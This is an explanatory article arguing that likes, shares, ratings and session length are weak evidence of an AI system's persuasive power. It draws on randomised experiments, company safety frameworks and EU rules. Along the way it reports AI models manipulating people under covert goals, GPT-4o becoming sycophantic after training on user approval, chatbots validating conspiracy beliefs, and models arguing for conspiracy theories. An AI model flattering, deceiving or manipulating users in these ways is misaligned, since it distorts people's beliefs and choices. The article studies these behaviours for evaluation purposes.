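# Why engagement metrics are weak evidence when evaluating AI persuasion capability

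## What does it mean to say that an AI system is persuasive?

Persuasion is changing what people believe, favour or do by communicating with them. Advertisers, campaigners, doctors and parents do this, and more recently so do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These models write arguments on request, answer objections, and can talk to a great many people at once, so researchers, companies and governments want to know how well they persuade.

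Someone who calls an AI model persuasive may be thinking of thousands of likes on a post it wrote, or of an experiment in which people's opinions shifted after a conversation with it. Likes are an engagement metric, a measure of recorded reactions to content. Other examples are shares, comments, clicks, votes, thumbs-up ratings and time spent. These metrics are easy to collect in large numbers and help show whether a message reached anyone, but whether it changed anyone's mind is a separate question.

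In a town debating a lower speed limit, a resident's belief is what she takes to be true, for example that slower traffic would mean fewer accidents. Her attitude is her evaluation of the policy, which researchers usually record on a numerical scale, for instance from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Her behaviour is what she does, such as signing a petition or driving more slowly. The three do not always match. She may accept the accident figures and still dislike the limit, or favour it and never sign anything.

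*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. Manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Companies' and regulators' rules on persuasion mostly address manipulation, but a shift in someone's opinion may come from either one.

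### Capability, propensity and impact

"This model is persuasive" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

- **Persuasion capability** is how far a system can move people when it tries to and they attend to it.
- **Propensity** is how often a system attempts to persuade or uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.
- **Real-world impact** is how far opinions or behaviour in a population change because a system is in use.

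A model's ability to persuade, its tendency to try, and its impact on people don't imply one another. A highly capable model may have no impact because its developer has trained it not to try to persuade people, or because nobody reads what it writes. A weak persuader with a hundred million users may have more impact than a strong one with a thousand. A model can also try constantly to persuade people and fail.

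Akbulut and colleagues found direct evidence that a model's propensity to manipulate does not always match its success. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a covert goal, and then gave a final rating. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without asking for such tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They measured propensity by counting manipulative tactics in the transcripts, and what they call efficacy by how much people's beliefs and choices changed relative to a control condition.

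In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) reported for Google DeepMind that the model used manipulative tactics most when told to, but that the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Counting manipulative tactics in a model's output therefore cannot replace measuring the model's effect on people. The efficacy figure does not isolate manipulation either, because it includes everyone the model persuaded, whether through a manipulative tactic or a legitimate argument. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, so claims about real-world impact need separate evidence.

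The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU, makes much the same distinctions. It lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a dangerous capability, and the tendency to use capabilities in such ways as a propensity. It lists the number of people who use a model under another heading, with other facts about how a company releases it. User numbers are closely related to engagement metrics, and they are relevant there because a model can't influence people it doesn't reach, whatever it could do in a laboratory.

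### The comparison nobody can observe

Suppose a road-safety group puts a leaflet supporting the lower speed limit through our resident's door, and she then rates the limit at 58 out of 100. Did the leaflet persuade her?

The 58 cannot settle it. The missing piece is the rating she would have given if the leaflet had never arrived. Write Y for her rating. The effect on her is Y(with message) − Y(without message), and the treatment effect is the average of that difference over everyone in the study:

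treatment effect = average of [Y(with message) − Y(without message)]

Each resident either received the leaflet or did not, so one of the two numbers is missing for every person, and even careful questioning cannot recover it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Asking her before and after she reads the leaflet is better, but her answer could still change for another reason. For example, a car may have hit a child on the high street that week, which could raise support for the limit even among people who never saw the leaflet.

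Comparing readers with non-readers can be worse. Imagine that the group leaves its leaflets in the library for anyone to take. People who take one already lean towards the limit, and would have averaged 60 without reading it. People who walk past would have averaged 45. The leaflet adds 4 points for those who read it. A surveyor now finds readers at 64 and non-readers at 45, and credits the leaflet with 19 points:

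observed gap (19) = effect on readers (4) + difference that existed anyway (15)

Most of the apparent persuasive effect was already present before anyone read anything. The same error can affect any measurement in which people choose what to read and whether to react, as they usually do on social media.

Random assignment removes the second term. The group flips a coin for each of 2,000 households and delivers leaflets only to those that get heads. Because the coin flips are unrelated to anyone's opinions, the two sets of households would, on average, have given the same ratings if the group had delivered nothing. The households without leaflets are the control group, and their average rating estimates what the other households would have given without the leaflet. If households with the leaflet average 56 and the control group averages 52, the estimated treatment effect is 4 points. We still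 don't know how the leaflet affected our particular resident, and the estimate contains some error from chance, which shrinks as the sample grows.

A measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group receives. In persuasion research, the control group usually receives no message or has a conversation on an unrelated topic. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave control participants static information cards that favoured one option. Their results therefore show the effect of a conversation with the model compared with one-sided reading material, which is a harder comparison than no message. A 4-point effect in such a study is a different finding from a 4-point effect over no message.

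With this in hand, the measurements that people use for AI persuasion sort into five families.

| Family | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement counts | Likes on a post that a model wrote | Reactions from people who saw the post and chose to react |
| Ratings of persuasiveness | Readers score an argument from 1 to 7 for how convincing it is | Opinions about the text |
| Self-reported change | A user of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum awards a "delta" to a comment that changed their view | The person's own account of having moved |
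| Randomised before-and-after surveys | People rate a policy, talk to a model or join a control group, and rate it again | The difference in opinion between the groups |
| Observed behaviour | Participants decide whether to put money behind a choice | What people do when something is at stake |

Only the randomised survey includes the missing comparison by design. Researchers can add it to observed behaviour, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they asked participants in every condition to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money. But even a perfectly randomised trial with likes as its outcome would show only which message draws more likes, not whether either message changed anyone's mind.

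### Why the choice of measurement matters

Companies decide whether to release models, and regulators decide what to require of those companies, partly on evidence of how persuasive the models are. If a developer measured persuasion capability by likes, it could hold back a harmless model that writes popular jokes and release one that shifts opinions without drawing any visible reaction.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's protocols for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities. A representative explained in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* that the company tests for this capability partly with human participants. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically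 and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google specifies that "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI. This is again a treatment effect, but for a whole society rather than the 2,000 households, and counting reactions could not establish it.

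Google still labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends no stronger protection against theft of the model than it does for its biological and cyber thresholds, reasoning that harm from manipulation would build up slowly and that society has its own defences. But Google already uses the threshold. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about eleven pages on assessing that model against it, more than on the corresponding assessment for either cyber attacks or biological and other mass-casualty weapons. The report also has a section on independent external testing.

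OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's document, in April 2025. The first version had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and do not meet its definition of severe harm.

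*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an unnamed safety researcher outside the company who thought terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with malicious persuasion. The researcher said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. But Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called OpenAI's change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems come close to posing them.

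The most detailed objection came from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find only one criterion that persuasion might not meet, "instantaneous or irremediable", and he doubted that it failed even that one, because a model might persuade people not to want the damage reversed. He also pointed to OpenAI's old "Critical" level for persuasion, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. He argued that society could not cope with such a model, and that a preparedness framework exists to track a risk long before it gets that far.

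OpenAI and its critics are partly arguing about different claims. OpenAI's substitutes deal with attempts to misuse a model and the consequences of those attempts. Its critics worry about capability, which monitoring after release will reveal late, if at all. The argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release now looks weak. Within a year, Akbulut and colleagues had published a method and results for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google had already reported some of those results when it released the model. Severity is harder to judge. Researchers cannot ethically run experiments that do people real harm, so the health studies tested choices such as dietary supplements, and those results are weak evidence of whether a model could swing an election.

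By late 2026 OpenAI's treatment of persuasion was somewhat inconsistent. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. For the other three, OpenAI sets tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation it does neither, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company is rewriting that framework, but a model's hacking ability prompted the change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, still judges that model under the framework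 and links to the April 2025 version, which does not include persuasion.

The EU gives companies less room to leave persuasion out. Providers that follow its code must always assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission defines harmful manipulation as deliberately distorting what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, either on a large scale or among people who make important decisions. It also expects rigorous evaluations, such as those with large enough samples, adequate statistical power and control of confounding variables, which are outside factors that could produce the same result. A count of likes doesn't control for these factors, for the same reason as in the example of the library leaflets.

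The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks that include harmful manipulation, and that the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. It is less clear what companies should test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the code's signatories discussed what a realistic manipulation scenario would be, considering chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. The choice of scenario will affect the measurements, because it is much easier to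 randomly assign people to a conversation with a chatbot than to large numbers of posts.

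## What do likes, shares, votes and comments record?

Before someone likes a social media post, the platform shows it to her, she notices it, it prompts a feeling or a question, and she decides to press a button that other people may see. The post may persuade her along the way, but she can like it without being persuaded, and many people who are persuaded never press anything.

### From the feed to the button

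Suppose the road-safety group now posts its argument for the lower speed limit online. Our resident can react only if the platform's ranking algorithm puts the post where she will look. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how much position matters in *The Ranking Effect*. They showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with ten posts in each, and asked them to pick one to three that they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%, but did not significantly change participants' ratings of its relevance, trustworthiness or quality. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice.

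A user may also react to a post without reading it. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people vote on 73% of posts without reading the content, which means that many votes are based only on the headline.

People who engage with a post may not agree with it. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts about racial justice to more than 130,000 Facebook users, and the comments were overwhelmingly negative. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but used the reaction buttons less. Women reacted more than men but commented far less. An evaluator who adds up comments would therefore count much hostility as success, and one who adds up likes would sample a different set of people.

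The user then has to act, which very few people do. Donati and Song's figures from a later experiment with about a million Facebook users imply that only about 0.5% of those who saw a post without visible comments engaged with it in any way, including those who just clicked to expand it.

People also use public reactions to present themselves to friends, though the evidence that this shapes likes is weaker than one might expect. In June 2024, the platform X stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. If embarrassment had been holding people back, likes for politicians, extremists and OnlyFans accounts should have risen relative to likes for singers and gamers. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) examined 153,704 posts and found no detectable rise in the first four weeks. Some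 of the 203 users they surveyed said they would be modestly more willing to like such content in private. However, people can still see who liked their own posts, and reposts and comments remain public.

Some votes do not reflect anyone's opinion of the content. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a program that voted at random on Reddit for five months, and concluded from periodic checks that the site was counting its votes. In 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, planted upvotes that users could not tell from real ones on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These researchers worked within ethical limits, but Sinan Aral, who studies online ratings, warned MIT News that political operatives and marketers have reasons to do the same thing.

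### Two messages and 10,000 readers

A like does not show what someone thought before reading a post, even if that person is real and read it carefully. Our resident may have supported the speed limit for years, in which case her like records agreement that already existed. It looks identical to a like from a neighbour who changed his mind that morning.

An invented example shows how badly engagement metrics can mislead. Two messages each reach 10,000 readers, half of whom already agree with them. Message A delights supporters but changes nobody's mind. Message B is a dry argument that persuades 2% of opponents.

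| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who react | 5% of 5,000 = 250 | 1% of 5,000 = 50 |
| Opponents who react | 1% of 5,000 = 50 | 1% of 5,000 = 50 |
| Total reactions | 300 | 100 |
| Opponents won over | 0 | 2% of 5,000 = 100 |

Engagement puts A ahead by three to one, although B did all the persuading. The arithmetic behind the two results is:

reactions = 5,000 × supporters' reaction rate + 5,000 × opponents' reaction rate

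people won over = 5,000 × share of opponents who change their minds

The first line does not include the share of opponents who change their minds, so no one can calculate that share from the total of 300 alone, and collecting more reactions does not help. Splitting the total into supporters and opponents would help a little, but platforms don't record which side each person was on before reading.

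The example proves only that the two rankings can disagree. With other numbers they would agree, and finding out how often they agree requires experiments that record both reactions and opinions.

Reactions from real accounts are, however, decent evidence of reach, meaning that a message appeared on people's screens, and platforms often show popular posts to more people. Suppose a third message wins over only 0.5% of opponents but is lively enough to reach 100,000 readers, half of them opponents. It wins over 250 people, more than B does. B still persuades a larger share of its readers, but engagement is relevant to real-world impact because it reflects the size of the audience and can increase it.

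### Votes that follow votes

People also react to other people's reactions. This is hard to establish by watching a website, because a comment with many early votes may collect more simply by being good. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that separating the influence of early votes from the comment's quality requires assigning those votes at random.

*Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), reports an experiment with planted votes on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* gives the numbers. Over five months, the researchers gave 4,049 new comments a single upvote and 1,942 a single downvote, and left 95,290 alone as a control group. Users, unaware of the planted votes, then cast 308,515 votes. A planted upvote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive than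 in the control group, and by the end those comments had scores 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them with upvotes.

The herding appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but MIT News reports none for economics, IT, entertainment or general news. Taylor adds that a planted vote drew more people into voting and also raised the proportion of upvotes among the same kinds of voters. This suggests that the number beside a comment changed some people's judgement of that comment. The votes do not record whether anyone changed their view of the political issue under discussion.

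Later results are less consistent. In an experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments, including controls, Glenski and Weninger found that one planted upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not reliably raise that of comments. One planted downvote cut comment scores by 37%, with no sign of the offsetting upvotes that Muchnik and colleagues had seen. A plausible reason is that Reddit sorts by score, so fewer people see a downvoted comment and can upvote it, whereas the site in the earlier study sorted only by time. Chan and colleagues found that displaying vote counts made no significant difference to what people picked, but all their posts had already reached the top of a popular feed, so high counts may have done little to distinguish them.

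The size of the herding effect evidently depends on the site. If an AI model's post and a person's post differ in score by 10% or even 25%, the gap may have begun with one early vote. Averaging over thousands of posts removes that kind of luck, but not a steady advantage such as loyal followers who upvote whatever an account publishes.

Votes can also change what happens to a post afterwards, so a vote total partly causes the attention it seems to measure. On Stack Overflow, Wachs and colleagues found that a planted upvote made a question more visible and more likely to receive an answer. The question's author also became 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's question within four weeks.

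### Rival messages reach different people

Random assignment should solve much of this, but A/B tests on advertising platforms randomize only which of two versions of an ad each user is eligible to see. Not all eligible users see the ad. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, the platform holds an auction that combines advertisers' bids with a prediction of how that person will respond to the ad. The prediction depends on the ad's content, so the two versions go to different kinds of people. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

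In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018), Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a similar problem with research concluding that ads persuade better when they match a person's psychological profile. The original researchers agreed in *Reply to Eckles et al.* that Facebook's algorithms could threaten the validity of such studies in general, but argued that the algorithms were unlikely to explain their results.

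Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, documented this process in a test of job advertisements for the City of Detroit. Facebook delivered the ads to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. The gap is modest, but gender is one of the few traits Facebook discloses, and advertisers cannot check or correct for differences in the traits it does not disclose.

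The distortion can make the better ad look worse. Braun and Schwartz illustrate this with an imaginary audience of "Poets" and "Quants", who see either an ad built on words or one built on numbers. The effects below are percentage-point increases in the response the advertiser wants.

| | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among viewers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 ≈ 20 |
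| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 ≈ 24 |

The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad gets the higher average because the algorithm sent it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either ad. The advertiser sees only the averages in the last column, not how they were calculated, and wrongly concludes that the numbers ad works better.

Real A/B tests often have uneven audiences. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms. In 22% of comparisons of user characteristics, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 of Meta's "Lift" tests, where a randomly chosen control group sees none of the campaign's ads, the figure was 0.16%.

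Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time, and they point out that the unevenness is deliberate. The test suits advertisers, who usually want to know how an ad and its targeting will perform together, but it doesn't show which text is more persuasive. Giving each ad its own control group doesn't fix this. Braun and Schwartz explain that it yields a sound estimate of each ad's effect on its own audience, but subtracting one estimate from the other still compares effects on two different audiences.

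Careful settings can reduce the problem. Donati and Song split their budget evenly, launched all versions at once, showed each person an ad only once, and told Facebook to maximise reach instead of engagement. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in the few tests (about twenty) that used the strictest matching settings, though they do not claim that these settings guarantee equal audiences.

Uneven delivery remains a problem even when a study measures a better outcome than likes. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes a project that used Meta ads to deliver both its videos and its opinion polls. Its analyses suggest that Meta did not distribute the ads at random, and poll respondents in the treatment and control groups differed somewhat in age.

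### Thumbs-up ratings and long conversations

Chatbots also have engagement metrics, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, session length, and how often people come back. Some of the earlier problems are smaller here. A thumbs-up is normally private, so users have little opportunity to copy others or perform for an audience, and a company can assign users to different models without an advertising auction influencing who sees which one. However, a user's approval of an answer doesn't show that it changed her opinion, and she may have approved because it left her opinion unchallenged.

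OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

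Before release, OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the positive signals and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

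OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The episode does show that approval ratings can be high while a model is telling people what they want to hear. Suppose our resident's neighbour, who opposes the speed limit, asks two chatbots about it. The first praises his reasoning and gets a thumbs-up. The second gives him the accident figures and moves him from 30 to 40 on the 100-point scale, but annoys him enough to get a thumbs-down. A company that ranked the chatbots by approval would choose the first, even though only the second changed his view.

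Users may give a thumbs-up whether a response left their belief unchanged, strengthened it or corrected it with a good argument. Agreement can push people further in the direction they were already heading, and OpenAI said that the withdrawn model had validated doubts and fuelled anger. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. The researchers also found about 50 cases in which users appeared to have adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the chatbot had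 validated, and most of these users expressed no regret.

Session length is no easier to interpret. A user may stop after two messages because the chatbot convinced her, or carry on for fifty because it didn't and she is enjoying the argument. Some very long conversations have little to do with argument. In conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for severe dependence, users consulted the chatbot for 40 to 300 or more exchanges, sometimes about whether to shower or eat first. Others in acute crisis wrote at similar length. These conversations were selected for being troubling, so they do not show that long sessions usually signal distress. Return visits are just as ambiguous, because some of the dependent users kept coming back after saying they meant to act on their own.

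## Does engagement rise and fall with persuasion when both are measured?

Some AI researchers use likes to measure persuasion. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) pairs tweets with similar meanings and treats the one with more likes as the more persuasive. The gap in likes had almost nothing to do with the time between the two tweets, which removes one rival explanation for the gap. But the pairs are evidence about persuasion only if tweets with more likes also change more minds. Few experiments record both reactions and opinions, and most of those concern adverts or posts rather than the output of AI models.

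### More reactions, less support

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, report the largest of them. They worked with Color of Change, the biggest online racial justice organisation in the United States, and reused real comments from their first Facebook campaign. They advertised posts about environmental justice, all with the same picture, text and link, to about a million new users. They randomly assigned each user to see a post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing ones, or one of each. Software hid new comments as they arrived, so later users saw only the ones the researchers had chosen.

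Uneven delivery could still have biased the comparison. Besides using the settings described earlier, Donati and Song bought enough advertising to reach at least 95% of the target audience, which left Facebook's algorithm little room to choose who saw which version. Facebook also shows a comment count under an advert but hides the comments until users click, so people couldn't know beforehand whether the comments were friendly. The share who clicked to expand the post should therefore have been the same in all three comment conditions, and it was, with each condition raising it by about 0.05 percentage points from 0.25% in the control group.

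Facebook does not record what users think of a cause, so the researchers ran a parallel survey experiment on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They recruited 5,077 people and analysed responses from the 3,868 who passed an attention check and finished. Everyone saw three posts, with two supportive comments under each, two opposing comments, or none. Participants then answered questions about the organisation and its causes, and decided whether to give the organisation part of a $100 lottery prize if they won.

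| Outcome | No comments | Supportive comments | Opposing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: reactions, comments and shares | 0.020% of people reached | No clear change | Up 43% |
| Facebook: clicks on the link | 0.228% of people reached | No clear change | Up 15% |
| Survey: attitudes towards the organisation and its causes | Baseline | No clear change | Down 0.12 standard deviations |
| Survey: chose to donate | 73% | No clear change | Down 5.3 points, or 7.2% |

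(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, which allows comparison across different scales.)

Donati and Song write in a summary for general readers that hostile comments would "show up on the dashboard as a win". Separating friendly reactions from angry ones would not have corrected this mistake, because nearly all the extra interactions on Facebook supported the post. Supporters may have rallied when they saw it under attack.

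The survey measured one engagement metric, viewing time, in the same people whose attitudes it measured. Participants looked at the posts about 40% longer when there were comments, whether supportive or opposing, but only the opposing comments shifted attitudes. An evaluator could not have determined from viewing time which comments had shifted attitudes, or in which direction.

The Facebook percentages are based on few reactions. With about 264,000 people in each group, a 43% rise means roughly 24 interactions added to about 53. The gap between opposing and supportive comments held up under a stricter statistical test, but the comparison with no comments became less precise.

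A more serious limit is that the reactions and the attitudes come from different samples. The Facebook users never reported their opinions, and the survey participants could not "like" the posts in the ordinary way. The survey also showed everyone the comments, whereas only about 0.3% of the Facebook users expanded the post. The drop of 0.12 standard deviations therefore applies to people who see the comments, and the average effect on the million Facebook users must have been far smaller. Because the survey's control group also saw the posts, the survey measured only how hostile comments changed the posts' effect and can't establish whether the posts persuaded anyone.

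Engagement might even have been the better guide for a fundraiser. If 15% more people click through to the website and each is 7.2% less likely to give, donations rise:

1.15 × 0.928 ≈ 1.07

Donati and Song make a similar calculation but doubt its main assumption, that the extra visitors are as generous as the usual ones. Many of the extra visitors came from conservative areas, so they may well be less generous.

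### Comparisons across many messages

Donati and Song varied the comments under one advert, but an evaluator who wants to rank messages needs to know whether messages that draw more engagement also persuade more.

Harmony Labs, a non-profit that studies media influence, and Swayable, a company that measures the effects of adverts, tested this with 18 videos on progressive causes, from immigration to tax reform. They promoted the videos on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Separately, 10,000 people watched either one of the videos or an unrelated public-service film, then said whether they agreed with the video's points and would act on the issue. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* reports no correlation between engagement and the change in opinion.

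Two of the videos defended DACA, a programme that protects people from deportation if they came to the US illegally as children. "Heartache", which showed crying children separated from their parents, was one of the most engaging videos, but it left the most conservative viewers less supportive of DACA than the control group. The other, a sarcastic split-screen video, drew far less engagement and raised support even among the most conservative viewers.

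*Putting Metrics to the Test*, which Coffman wrote for Swayable, concludes that engagement metrics "aren't a viable proxy". Swayable sells the alternative, and both write-ups end by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Neither reports the correlation, its margin of error, or the number of people who watched each video.

Those omissions matter because a noisy test can hide a real relationship. Suppose Swayable divided its 10,000 participants evenly, giving each video about 280 viewers and 280 controls. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone would then shift each video's measured effect by about 4.2 percentage points in a typical case (the standard error). Suppose also that the videos' true effects differed by a standard deviation of 2 points. Then:

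observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(2² ÷ (2² + 4.2²)) ≈ true correlation × 0.43

Under these assumptions, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.43. With 18 videos, an observed correlation of zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.47 either way, so the test could have missed even a perfect relationship. Swayable may have used finer scales, and it plotted dozens of combinations of videos and audiences, though each included fewer people. In Swayable's slides on a larger collection of its tests, 60% of the measured effects were positive, including 13% that reached the usual 95% confidence level, which also suggests a lot of noise. The 18 videos are a good reason not to assume that engagement tracks persuasion, but they are weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

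Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* adds that more views could even mean less persuasive power in some cases. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2011) had already found such a pattern with many more messages. Tucker recruited about 60 people for each of 396 video adverts for everyday products. Half watched the advert and half watched one for something else. On average, watching an advert raised the share of people who said they were likely to buy the product by 6.6 percentage points. Groups of 30 are too small to show much about a single advert, but a trend can be seen across all 396. Adverts were about 10% less persuasive for every million views they had collected online.

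The trend held when Tucker left out people who had already seen or heard of the advert, so boredom does not explain it. But the estimate is only about twice its standard error, so the true decline could be much smaller. Tucker attributes the decline to adverts that spread because they are provocative or outrageous, which does little to sell the product. Adverts that drew many comments as well as many views did not show the decline, and participants tended to rate them as funny or attractive.

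In Tucker's data, a large number of comments was a sign of a persuasive advert, while Donati and Song found that hostile comments reduced support. The findings are compatible because Tucker used the number of comments to infer the kind of advert, whereas Donati and Song changed the comments people read beneath an advert. But an evaluator who knows only that a post has 500 comments cannot tell which finding applies.

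Tucker also estimated the total persuasion each advert achieved:

total persuasion = number of viewers × average effect per viewer

By this rough calculation, an advert's total effect kept growing with its views until it had 3 to 4 million, which only 6% of adverts reached. Below that level, a larger audience more than made up for a weaker effect on each viewer.

### Believing and sharing

Shares look like better evidence than views, since a person who shares a claim presumably believes it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this assumption. In the last of their four experiments, 1,272 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, wrote a social media post about it, and said how likely they would be to share the post publicly. Each then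 talked to one of four AI models, which was instructed to argue for or against the theory, and repeated the three tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved beliefs both ways. They raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory, and lowered it by 17 to 25 when they argued against. (GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when its instructions were to raise it.)

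Conversations against the conspiracy theory changed what participants were willing to post much more than conversations in favour of it did. After conversations against the theory, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After conversations in favour, the share who would publish a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Someone monitoring only posts would therefore have largely missed the AI that spread conspiracy theories, though they would have noticed the one that debunked them.

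Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. The difference remained even among participants whose belief had not shifted in the direction the AI was pushing, so the posts reflected something besides belief.

Changes in sharing gave some indication of changes in belief. Across participants, the two had a correlation of 0.41 when the AI argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against. These are the clearest positive figures among the experiments here, but one change accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other in the first case and 12% in the second. For ethical reasons, participants never published their posts, so the figures concern what people said they would share.

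### When likes themselves change minds

The best defence of engagement metrics is that reactions can contribute to persuasion. A reader who sees that thousands of people like an argument may take it more seriously. Likes would then be one cause of persuasion, even if they measure it badly.

In July 2020, researchers tried this on 1,384 people in Ireland, Italy and the United States. Each participant read six tweets by strangers about COVID-19, three putting public health first and three putting the economy first. For some participants, one side's tweets had 50 to 100 likes and the other side's had at most ten. In the control group, all six tweets had few likes. Participants then rated policies such as closing the borders.

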